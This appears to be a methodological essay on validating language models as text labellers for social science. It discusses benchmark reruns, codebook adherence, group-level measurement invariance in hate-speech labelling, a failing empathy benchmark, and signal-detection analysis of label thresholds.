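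But Haiku 4.5 returned no valid label for 266 of the 498 implicit-hate items. Its accuracy of 25.5 percent matches 127 correct answers out of 498, so the scoring seems to have counted missing labels as wrong. Haiku 4.5 was right on about 55 percent of the 232 items it did label, compared with 60 percent for Opus 5 on the full set, though those 232 items may have been easier. Even so, most of the 27-point gap probably comes from missing labels rather than wrong ones. Eleven of the 19 models failed to label more than 100 items on this task. A researcher loses an item whether its label is missing or wrong, but a stricter output format might recover some of the missing labels, while it would not help a model that misunderstands implicit hate.

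Applying the formula to all 342 scores (19 models on 18 tasks) gives a better idea of the interaction's usual size. Differences in task difficulty account for about 85 percent of the variation, measured in squared distances from the grand mean. Models' general ability accounts for 8 percent and interactions for 7 percent. Task difficulty doesn't help in choosing a model, because a hard task is hard for all of them. With task difficulty set aside, general ability accounts for 54 percent of the differences between models and interactions for 46 percent.

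A typical interaction is just under five points, about the same as a typical difference between a model's average and the grand mean. Judging by the widths of the published ranges, roughly a tenth of the interaction is sampling error, so most of it would probably appear again with new items. Missing answers don't explain the result either, since the split is still 54 to 46 without implicit hate.

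### General ability and specific aptitude

However, there is good evidence that models differ mainly in one general ability. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a single number per model can summarise much of a large table of scores. Researchers look for such numbers with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They use it to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain why many test scores rise and fall together.

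Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied the method to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns argues that earlier analyses of this kind have the same weakness. Language models are built in a wide range of sizes, and larger ones tend to do better on most benchmarks, whereas no obvious design feature explains general ability in people.

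Kearns then built a statistical model that accounts for size separately and lets it affect several distinct abilities. This model removed the dominant factor and fitted the scores better, by measures that favor simpler explanations. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size.

A strong general factor shows that large models tend to beat small ones. It is much less informative for choosing between two models of similar size, as researchers often must. The leaderboard results also come from general tests, many of them tests of reasoning, rather than from codebooks for contested concepts.

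The labelling results from September 2026 show a good deal of general ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average, 65.8, and was never more than 5.4 points behind the best model on a task. A researcher who used it for all 18 tasks would have scored, on average, only 1.6 points per task below someone who picked the best model every time. But the researcher could only know it was a safe choice after seeing results from many tasks. Someone who had tested the 19 models on sentence ideology alone would have chosen Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which led that task by 0.3 points but averaged 7.9 points below the best model on the other 17 tasks.

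A model's general ability also predicts its score on some tasks much better than on others. On article ideology, the correlation between a model's score and its average on the other 17 tasks is 0.89. On sentence ideology it is 0.45, and it falls to about 0.20 without Llama 4 Scout, a weak model that did badly on almost every task.

The five models with the highest averages were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with averages between 63.0 and 65.8. General ability accounts for only about 15 percent of the differences among them on a given task. Roughly a third of the rest is probably sampling error, and the remainder is specific to the task. The choice among these five matters less because interactions are typically under three points, but they can be larger. On emotion, Opus 5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 13.7 points, although their averages over the 18 tasks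 were almost identical.

On 16 of the 18 tasks, the best model in 2026 beat GPT-4's 2023 score from the study by Ziems and colleagues. The exceptions were film character types, where GPT-4 was far ahead, and stance, where the two models scored about the same.

A better model can still mislabel items that an older one labelled correctly. Ibrahim and Zaki compared Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers with ChatGPT's from 2023, item by item, on 14 tasks. Gemini was more accurate, at 66 percent against 49 percent, but it missed 719 of the 3,113 items that ChatGPT had labelled correctly, or 23 percent. Some of those 719 were surely lucky guesses by ChatGPT, particularly on tasks with two possible answers. On power and toxicity, which are both two-answer tasks, Gemini correctly labelled 270 items that ChatGPT had missed and missed 192 that ChatGPT had labelled correctly. A researcher who switches to a better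 model mid-project should therefore expect many labels to change, some for the worse.

General rankings help researchers draw up a shortlist. They would have ruled out Llama 4 Scout for nearly every task here, while a researcher who relied on the stance test alone might have picked GPT-OSS 120B. But the rankings can't order the models on the shortlist, because those models differ least in general ability. Scores on a few hundred labelled items from the task itself can separate the candidates if the gaps are large. If the gaps are only two or three points, a sample that small can't show which model is best, and the researcher can reasonably choose on other grounds, such as price.

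## Does the model mean the same thing by the label as the researcher does?

Testing candidate models on the task itself shows which one makes the fewest errors, but not why the errors occur. One common cause is that the model applies a label in a different sense than the researcher does.

A language model's training data contains many uses of a term like "hate speech", in laws, news reports and online arguments that disagree about what it covers. From these the model learns a working definition, which is the rule it applies when it uses the label. The researcher's codebook is a few lines in the prompt, and those lines have to override what the model already associates with the term. Many researchers give the model only a word or short phrase, so it has only its working definition to apply.

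A difference between the model's working definition and the codebook does little harm if the two give the same label to nearly every text. Otherwise, the model's errors cluster on the texts where the two give different labels.

### Do models follow a codebook?

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) describe two assumptions a researcher can make. Under the "universal label" assumption, the model needs only a category's name and perhaps a minimal definition, because it learned the rest in training. Under the codebook assumption, the model follows the researcher's definition and exclusions, even where they depart from ordinary usage. Many researchers rely on the universal label assumption without saying so, although valid measurement requires the codebook assumption to hold.

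Halterman and Keith tested this with three political science codebooks, on protests, political violence and party manifestos, and texts that people had already coded with them. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, had trouble following the codebooks' constraints. Rewriting the codebooks in a more structured format helped only modestly. Training the model on labelled examples from one of the datasets helped much more, raising its F1 from 0.53 to 0.76 (pooled over all the texts, not averaged by class). Mistral 7B is weak by 2026 standards, so these results are only a rough guide to how current models handle codebooks.

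Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave models definitions written by experts, definitions written by another language model, altered definitions, and definitions swapped between labels. The swap is the most informative condition. If a prompt swaps the definitions of "sarcastic" and "sincere", a model that works from the definitions will reverse its answers, while a model that works from the label names will answer as before.

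Explicit definitions could improve accuracy, but the models did not apply them consistently and often relied on what they had learned in training. Definitions helped more in specialised domains than on general tasks, which makes sense if models learn firmer meanings for everyday words than for technical ones. This is a problem for social scientists, because many of their constructs have everyday names.

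### The same sentence about seven groups

A model can also apply a label differently to different groups of people. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, looked for this by changing only the group a sentence was about. They took 421 templates from HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short test sentences. Each template is a sentence with a gap for a group's name, and has versions for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All seven versions have the same gold label, which is "hateful" for 325 templates and "non-hateful" for 96.

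In September 2026 they ran four models from Chinese developers on the test. The prompt named the construct and the two permitted labels but did not define hate speech. On the full HateCheck set, all four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, which is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. Many researchers would accept any of the four models on that evidence.

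A measuring instrument also needs measurement invariance, the property of applying the same construct in the same way to every group measured. For a yes-or-no label, this amounts to a condition on the chance that the model flags a text:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hateful}, g) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hateful}) \quad \text{for every group } g$$

The same has to hold for texts that are not hateful. To see how far a model departs from this, Wang and Song calculated an excess miss rate for each group:

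$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left( e_{t,g} - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{h \neq g} e_{t,h} \right)$$

T is the set of hateful templates, and e is 1 if the model missed the template's sentence about that group and 0 if it caught it. If a model misses the sentence about women but catches the other six versions, the template adds 1 to the sum for women and subtracts one sixth from the sum for each other group. Each comparison is between versions of the same template, so a group can't get a bad result just because its test sentences were harder.

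| Model | Balanced accuracy, full HateCheck | Hateful templates where the label changed with the group | Excess miss rate for women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 |

Hy4 missed about 9 percent of the hateful sentences when they were about women and about 1 percent when they were about another group. For example, it missed "Women are just so sickening" but called the sentence hateful when any of the other six groups replaced women. It also missed more of the sentences about immigrants, by 2.9 points. The intervals for MiniMax's gap include zero, so it may have had none.

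These differences between groups barely affect the overall score. Hy4 missed roughly 30 hateful sentences about women, or 1.3 percent of the 2,275 hateful sentences built from the templates, so eliminating those misses would raise its balanced accuracy by less than a point. MiniMax treated the groups most evenly but had the lowest balanced accuracy of the four models, so a researcher who chose the model with the best score would have chosen a worse one for comparing groups.

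This gap can distort a study that compares groups. If a set of posts contained 1,000 hateful statements about women and 1,000 about another group, Hy4 would find about 910 of the first kind and 990 of the second at the rates above. The researcher would wrongly conclude that women receive less hate speech than the other group. Real posts are longer and messier than HateCheck's sentences, so the true gap on a platform could be larger or smaller.

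Comparing raw error rates can also make a model look much more biased than it is. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless sentences about Black people, and no more than 3.6 percent for any other group. On identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. In eight of GLM's 13 false alarms on sentences about Black people, the speaker was reclaiming a slur, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups.

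Wang and Song note that earlier studies also found the gap for women. In the 2021 study that introduced HateCheck, fine-tuned BERT classifiers made about twice as many errors on women as on other groups, and a later study found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Wang and Song did not test current models from American developers, so their audit doesn't show whether the strongest models in 2026 have the same gap.

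### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song also asked each model for a short reason with every label. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, describing it as personal dislike of one individual, but labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful, describing it as aversion to a group. For "I have so much disdain for these women", Hy4 identified the target as a group of women but cited the lack of dehumanising or violent content as a reason against labelling it hateful. It did not apply this requirement to the version about trans people.

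To count such cases, Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for fixed word patterns. They looked for templates where a model missed the sentence about women, giving as its reason that no group was the target or that the matter was personal, but cited a protected group in its reason for a correct answer on the same template. They found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates Hy4 missed, nine of DeepSeek's 16 and four of GLM's six. MiniMax missed only two templates, and neither showed the contrast.

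The reasons the models gave can't establish that they missed these sentences because they read them as personal. Models' explanations often don't match the process that produced the answer, so Wang and Song treat the reasons as stated criteria and not as causes. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, and a model that has just written "non-hateful" will tend to write something that justifies it. For a sentence that expresses contempt, "this is only personal" is about the most natural justification available. The reasons for misses would therefore differ somewhat from the reasons for correct answers, whatever caused the misses.

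There is better evidence that the misses are systematic, whatever their cause. HateCheck links many sentences to versions with disguised spelling. On linked pairs with the same gold label, Hy4's errors had a correlation of 0.55, which random errors would not produce. When it missed a sentence in plain spelling, it tended to miss the disguised version too.

One could also object that the seven versions of a template don't always mean the same thing. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to an identity the speaker could have left out. A careful human reader might take a threat against "that woman" as a threat against an individual, and the same threat against "that trans person" as an attack on a group. HateCheck labels both hateful. The objection has some force for sentences of this type, and three of the models got some of them wrong.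 It doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which attacks women in general.

### What a definition changed

If the models lacked only a definition, supplying one should have closed the gap. Wang and Song reran the 2,947 template sentences with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. It describes hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, and lists sex among the protected characteristics.

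Hy4's excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's hardly changed. Neither Hy4's drop nor DeepSeek's was statistically significant, and the intervals run from a drop of about four points to a rise of half a point. The definition may have helped somewhat, and DeepSeek's misses on women fell from 16 to nine, but a clear gap remained in both models. For a threat to murder "that woman", DeepSeek's explanation now used the definition's wording to justify the old answer, stating that the speaker was not targeting her for belonging to a protected group.

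The definition had a much clearer effect on sentences about immigrants. It names national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and adding it to the prompt raised Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught without the definition, on the ground that the definition did not list immigrants. HateCheck's gold labels count immigrants as a protected group, so the scoring treats these as errors. But Hy4 was following the written rule, and a human coder who read it strictly might have done the same. The errors are therefore at least partly due to the codebook, which does not match the gold labels.

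Wang and Song conclude that models obey a definition's omissions while resisting its inclusions. One definition, with one relevant inclusion and one relevant omission, is thin support for a general rule. What the experiment does establish is that the same model, in the same run, can take one part of a definition literally and leave another part largely without effect. A researcher therefore can't check whether a model has adopted a codebook by testing a single clause of it. (Wang and Song tried only this wording. How to compare prompts properly is a matter for validation, which a later section covers.)

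### Rude or intolerant

Political communication researchers distinguish incivility, which is a matter of tone (insults, swearing, contempt), from intolerance, which is a matter of content, such as the claim that a group of people deserves fewer rights or is inferior by nature. A text can have either without the other. "You are human garbage" is rude but does not attack anyone for belonging to a group, while a courteous essay can argue for taking the vote away from a minority.

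All four models in the audit tended to treat rudeness as hate speech. They gave the same wrong answer on 26 HateCheck sentences. Wang and Song calculate that all four would have been wrong on about 2.7 sentences if their errors had been independent within each type of test sentence. Of the 26, 24 were abuse of an individual, such as "You are human garbage", or attacks on targets that are not protected groups. HateCheck labels these 24 non-hateful.

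The models' working definition of hate speech was thus broader than the benchmark's on personal abuse, but for two of them it was also narrower on contempt for women. A single strictness setting can't describe both differences.

The prompt is partly responsible for this. It gave the labels "hateful" and "non-hateful" without defining them, and in ordinary English "You are human garbage" is hateful. We can't tell from the run with the definition whether a clearer prompt would have fixed this, because that run covered only the templates that name a group. Researchers who want to measure intolerance should at least include rude but tolerant texts in their test data, because typical hateful and typical harmless texts get the same label under both constructs.

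Polite intolerance causes the reverse error. Hy4 labelled "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as non-hateful and called it political commentary on immigration policy. The sentence contains no insult or slur. Reasonable codebooks could differ on whether it is hate speech, so the codebook has to specify how to label it.

A model can also mix up closely related categories within a single construct. Ibrahim and Zaki published a full breakdown of the decision model Jev's answers on the implicit hate task. Of the 75 posts Jev labelled as incitement, annotators had labelled 35 as threatening and only 23 as incitement. Jev's "incitement" was closer to the annotators' "threatening" than to their "incitement", so a researcher who counted Jev's labels would have reported a trend in the wrong kind of speech. Jev also labelled 182 of the 498 posts "stereotypical", while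 annotators had used that label for 83.

### Negative words in a text that isn't negative

A model can also respond more to a text's wording than to how the writer uses it. MiniMax, the model that treated groups most evenly, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it. Its output described the phrase as a quotation but still counted it against the text. These errors were spread evenly over the groups, so a test of invariance would not have revealed them.

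Wang and Song ran a larger test on film reviews. They asked the four models to label about 4,880 reviews as positive or negative. Some were originals, and others were versions that crowd workers in an earlier project had edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict. Accuracy was between 78 and 90 percent, depending on the model, on reviews edited from negative to positive, and between 94 and 98 percent on all other reviews. There was no comparable drop for reviews edited from positive to negative. A negative review keeps many of its negative words after a light edit, and those words seem to push the models toward a negative label.

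All four models were wrong on 170 of the texts, and 83 of these were negative reviews that workers had edited to be positive. The models explained their answers by citing leftover negativity or sarcasm. They may be right, because if a worker changes "I hated it" to "I loved it" but leaves the complaints about the acting, the result may read as sarcastic or mixed. The gold label records only what the worker was told to produce. The audit can't show whether the models overweighted gloomy words or the edits failed to reverse the review, but it does show which texts a researcher ought to read by hand.

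The same problem exists wherever a construct and a tone usually go together. A speech that supports a climate law may consist mostly of warnings about floods, and a kind reply to a bereaved person may be full of words about death. A model that relies on tone would classify most texts correctly but fail on ones like these.

### Nineteen models and one empathy task

Like GPT-4 in 2023, newer models do very badly on the empathy task. In the September 2026 rerun, all 19 language models scored between 20.6 and 31.4, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing, while the classifier Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned scored 71.6.

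Another study had good results with empathy. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, by then an old and cheap model, to score what therapists said in transcripts of real sessions. The intraclass correlation between its scores and those of trained students was 0.60 for emotional reactions, 0.66 for reflection, 0.73 for exploration and 0.75 for interpretation.

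Both studies take their labels from the same framework, EPITOME, which divides empathy in written support into three parts. Emotional reactions express warmth or concern, interpretations show an understanding of what the person feels, and explorations ask about experiences that the person has not described. (Reflection, meaning a reply that restates or builds on what the client said, is a separate idea that Chen and colleagues added from another school of counselling.)

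The benchmark in the rerun is called "empathy" but covers only exploration. Its three options are strong, weak and no exploration, so a warm reply that asks nothing belongs under "no exploration". Exploration is far from both the everyday meaning of empathy and the other parts of the framework. In the therapy transcripts, exploration scores correlated at only 0.13 with the average of the other three dimensions. A researcher who used this benchmark to choose a model for labelling warmth would be testing the wrong construct.

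The models identified empathy in too few replies. If they had applied the everyday meaning of the word and rewarded warmth, they should have identified it in too many. Jev's answers show the full pattern.

| Annotators' label | Jev: strong | Jev: weak | Jev: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong exploration | 4 | 26 | 136 |
| Weak exploration | 5 | 28 | 133 |
| No exploration | 0 | 13 | 153 |

Jev chose "none" for 422 of the 498 replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash did almost the same, and correctly labelled 4 percent of the replies with strong exploration, 15 percent of those with weak exploration and 91 percent of those with none. Putting nearly everything in one class also explains how a macro-F1 score can fall below random guessing, because macro-F1 is low for a model that does this even when its accuracy is not. The 19 models' accuracy was between 34 and 39 percent, slightly above the 33 percent that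 guessing would give.

The table shows that Jev did not simply mix up the answer options. Reassigning its three answers to the three gold labels in any other way would not match more than the 185 replies it already got right, because it answered "none" about equally often for every class. Worthless gold labels are also an unlikely explanation, since the fine-tuned classifier scored 71.6.

Jev's threshold for reporting exploration may have been too high. It reported exploration in 76 replies, and annotators agreed on 63 of them, or 83 percent, compared with the 67 percent expected from choosing replies at random. So its reports carried a weak signal, but it missed most of the cases. A high threshold can't fully explain this, because Jev also did not separate strong from weak exploration in the replies where it reported some. Of the 67 replies that it labelled weak, annotators had labelled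 28 weak and 26 strong.

The two studies also scored their models differently, and part of the contrast could come from that. Macro-F1 on three equal classes gives no credit for a near miss, whereas an intraclass correlation does. Chen and colleagues also used a version of the statistic that describes averaged ratings, which is higher than the figure for one rater against another. Their three human raters had an agreement of 0.83 on exploration as an average, and this corresponds to

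$$\frac{0.826}{3 - 2 \times 0.826} \approx 0.61$$

for a single rater. Still, the difference in scoring is too small to reconcile the results. If strong, weak and none count as 2, 1 and 0, Jev's answers have an ordinary correlation of about 0.12 with the gold labels. GPT-4o-mini's exploration scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of the students.

Model weakness does not explain the failure either. Chen and colleagues gave the same prompts to five newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the models' average agreement on the three EPITOME dimensions ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Models from the same three developers were among the 19 that did no better than chance on the benchmark.

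The remaining differences are in the prompts and the texts. Chen and colleagues' prompt defined every level of the scale. For exploration, a strong reply asks specific questions that label the client's experience, a weak one asks generic questions, and a reply that does neither gets a zero. The prompt also included the client's preceding words and asked the model to give a reason, citing phrases from the reply as evidence, before rating it. Each rating was the average of three runs. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Ziems and colleagues' prompt to allow a fair comparison with the 2023 results.

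The texts also differ, and a therapist's question in a recorded session may be easier to recognise as exploration than a line from a stranger on a peer-support site. But Chen and colleagues also tried their prompt on mental health posts from Reddit, where its scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with human ratings over the three dimensions. These models can therefore rate at least some peer support reasonably well. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the Reddit posts to refine the prompt. The therapy results are also less reliable than they look, because they rest on 50 utterances per dimension, rated by students rather than clinicians.

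Ibrahim and Zaki attribute the failure to the construct, because every system they tried, from tiny decision models to the most expensive language models, did badly on it. The results from therapy and Reddit make it hard to believe that exploration in general is the problem. The problem is more likely this version of the task, either what the prompt told the models or what it left out of the conversation. Neither study ran the detailed prompt on the benchmark's 498 replies. If that prompt brought the scores close to the fine-tuned classifier's 71.6, the old prompt would be the cause. If the scores stayed near 30, the problem would more likely be the texts and their labels.

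## Can a model understand a construct and still draw the line in the wrong place?

A model can share a researcher's definition of hate speech and still mislabel many posts because its threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before it applies the label, is in the wrong place. Even if it finds more evidence of hate in hateful posts than in harmless ones, it will miss some hateful posts if the threshold is too high and flag some harmless ones if it is too low.

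*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, and since half of the conclusions were valid, it was right 50 percent of the time. But a language model computes a score for every word it could write next, and the score for "yes" tended to exceed the score for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid. When the researchers counted an answer as yes only if this gap exceeded a cut-off, which they had chosen using different logical structures, accuracy rose to 81 percent. The model could tell valid from invalid conclusions fairly well, but its threshold for answering yes was so low that it accepted all of them.

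### Ranking and cutting

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the ability to tell two classes apart from the ability to draw the line between them in the right place. Suppose a model gives three hateful posts scores of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, and four harmless posts scores of 0.28, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. It flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.2 it flags all three hateful posts and one harmless one.

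Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of items outside the class that the model correctly excludes, and the false alarm rate is one minus specificity. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raises sensitivity from 0 to 1 and lowers specificity from 1 to 0.75.

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other item. In the example, the hateful post scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so Qwen3-0.6B could have an AUC of 0.89 while answering yes to everything.

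If a model returns only yes or no, a researcher sees a single point on this curve. That point is enough to estimate both abilities, on the assumption that the model's evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for true cases and for other items:

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{sensitivity}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right]$$

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two bell curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. It is positive for a model that applies the label sparingly and negative for one that applies it too readily. The equal widths are only an approximation. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions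 and found unequal widths in all of them.

### Opposite errors on the same tweets

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open seven-billion-parameter models on six tasks from TweetEval, a public collection of labelled tweets: hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each model did each task under four prompts: one gave plain instructions, one stressed safety and fairness, one described the model as a text-classification function, and one asked it to reason before answering.

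The table gives the results for the two harmful labels with plain instructions. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Task | Model | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.37 | −0.95 |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.43 | −0.80 |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
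| Offensive language | Mistral | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 1.55 | 0.14 |

Zephyr missed 73 percent of the offensive tweets, while Mistral labelled 60 percent of the harmless tweets as hate speech. Yet d′ stays between 1.19 and 1.55 throughout, so the models were about equally good at telling the classes apart. They differed far more in where they put the threshold. The threshold also moved between two closely related labels for the same model. Mistral was much too ready to label tweets as hate speech and slightly reluctant to label them as offensive, so its results on one label would have been a poor guide to its errors on the other. (The two tasks use different tweets, which may account for some of the shift.)

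Macro-F1 depends on both how well a model separates the classes and where it places its threshold. Zephyr had the highest macro-F1 on hate speech, with 72.2 against 66.2 for Qwen2.5 and 62.2 for Mistral, although its d′ was the lowest. With the same d′ and a threshold at the midpoint, Mistral would have had a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.75 and a macro-F1 of about 75. The differences in d′ between the models are small enough that they could be due to chance in a sample of 500 tweets. Zephyr's lead therefore came from a better-placed threshold, and there is no sign that it understood hate speech better.

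Zephyr also labeled 43.0 percent of the tweets as hateful, which matched the true share exactly. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 harmless ones, so the errors cancelled. With the same error rates, they would cancel only at that base rate. If 5 percent of the tweets were hateful, Zephyr would label 26 percent as hateful, and a researcher would need to know both error rates to correct the figure.

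Annotators had labelled 67.5 percent of the 280 tweets on abortion as opposed. Zephyr labelled only 27.9 percent as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9 percent, because all three chose the neutral label too often. Kotte suspects that the later stages of training, which teach models to give acceptable answers, make them avoid strong labels or overuse protective ones. The three models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test this. It is also unclear whether the stance errors come from a misplaced threshold or from a failure to recognise opposition, because labels alone can't distinguish the two.

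None of the prompts fixed these errors across models. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's share of opposed tweets from 43.9 to 37.1 percent, and the reasoning prompt raised it to 53.9. For Zephyr on hate speech, reasoning cut the miss rate from 32 to 20 percent, and the shares Kotte reports imply that its false alarm rate also fell slightly. Shifting the threshold could not have lowered both rates, so this is a gain in discriminability. All three models are small and were old by 2026, and Kotte warns that their error rates may not apply to larger systems.

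### Seven moderation systems, one set of sentences

Companies that moderate content often set their own threshold on a system's scores, but different systems' scores have no common scale. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built 958,500 hostile sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to action. They ran them through seven systems. The average hate score was 0.943 from Mistral's moderation service, 0.569 from GPT-4o and 0.514 from Google's Perspective API. For hostile sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 (OpenAI's moderation service) to 0.943 (Mistral's).

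A system that gives hate speech a low average score may still recognise it. Fasching and Lelkes also wrote friendly sentences about the same groups. Most systems gave the friendly sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, far below their scores for the hostile sentences. The systems were consistent on the easy contrast between hostile and friendly sentences but differed in how high they scored the hostile ones.

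They also converted scores to decisions differently. Mistral's service flagged sentences that scored above 0.629, and OpenAI's did so at about 0.40. Mistral's threshold was higher, but its scores were so high that nearly all the hostile sentences still passed it. A platform that switched providers and kept its old cut-off would therefore unintentionally change how much it removes. The general-purpose chat models were even harder to adjust, because the score at which their answer changed from no to yes varied with the group, and a single cut-off can't correct for that.

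Some of the disagreement was about what counts as hate speech. Mistral's service scored friendly sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.02. Changing the thresholds would not resolve this, because the two systems rank the sentences differently.

### The same instrument on a rarer construct

The right threshold for one construct is often wrong for a rarer one, even if the model is equally good at recognising both. Precision depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate p:

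$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and the model labels 1,000 posts.

| Base rate | True cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 0.08 |

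If half the posts in a heated forum are offensive and 5 percent are hateful, this model will look excellent at finding offensive language and poor at finding hate speech, even though it separates the classes equally well in both cases. There are 19 other posts for every hateful one, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are hateful posts.

A higher threshold recovers part of the loss. If the model's scores for positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until the false alarm rate is 1 percent lowers sensitivity to 0.59, but raises precision to 0.76 and F1 from 0.47 to 0.67. That is about the best F1 this model can reach at a base rate of 5 percent, compared with 0.90 at 50 percent. A misplaced threshold therefore explains part of the weakness on rare constructs, and fixing the rest would require a model that better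 separates positive from negative cases.

A high base rate has the opposite effect and can make a useless model look good. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) split hostile rhetoric into six closely related mechanisms: drawing a boundary between "us" and "them", presenting a group as a threat, scapegoating, contempt, dehumanisation and calls for harmful action. They tested five models on 600 items, 100 for each mechanism, to choose one for labelling 2.86 million posts about the 2024 US election. Human annotators had marked 262 of the 600 items as positive.

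The smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, had a recall of 0.976, a precision of 0.439 and an F1 of 0.600. (This is the F1 for the positive class, averaged over the six mechanisms.) A program that answered yes to every item would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 262/600, or 0.437. Its F1 would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.437 \times 1}{0.437 + 1} \approx 0.61$$

The program's F1 is 0.603 when averaged over the mechanisms in the same way as Gemma's score. Gemma's labels therefore show no skill, as its kappa of 0.011 also indicates.

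The base rate also distorts comparisons between the mechanisms. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had its highest F1 on scapegoating (0.84), compared with 0.80 on dehumanisation. But always answering yes would score 0.76 on scapegoating, where 61 percent of the items were positive, and 0.50 on dehumanisation, where 33 percent were. Kappa was 0.53 for scapegoating and 0.68 for dehumanisation, so the model was probably better at the mechanism with the lower F1.

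The precision formula works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new data, and they often don't. On the benchmark, Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged 17 of the 39 items without scapegoating, a false alarm rate of 44 percent. In the full collection, it flagged only about 0.2 percent of posts for scapegoating, so its false alarm rate there can't have been much above that. The benchmark's negative items were probably much harder, because Gerard and colleagues drew many of the candidates from posts that GPT-5 had marked as likely positives. Precision in the full collection is unknown, but if just one post in 1,000 was a false alarm, about half of the scapegoating flags were wrong.

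### When moving the threshold helps

Moving the threshold fixes a model that ranks items well but draws the line in the wrong place, and this fault isn't confined to tiny models. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 had written some of the messages, but it labelled at most 14 percent of its own as AI-written under any of the five prompts. Its confidence ratings still ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of its own messages.

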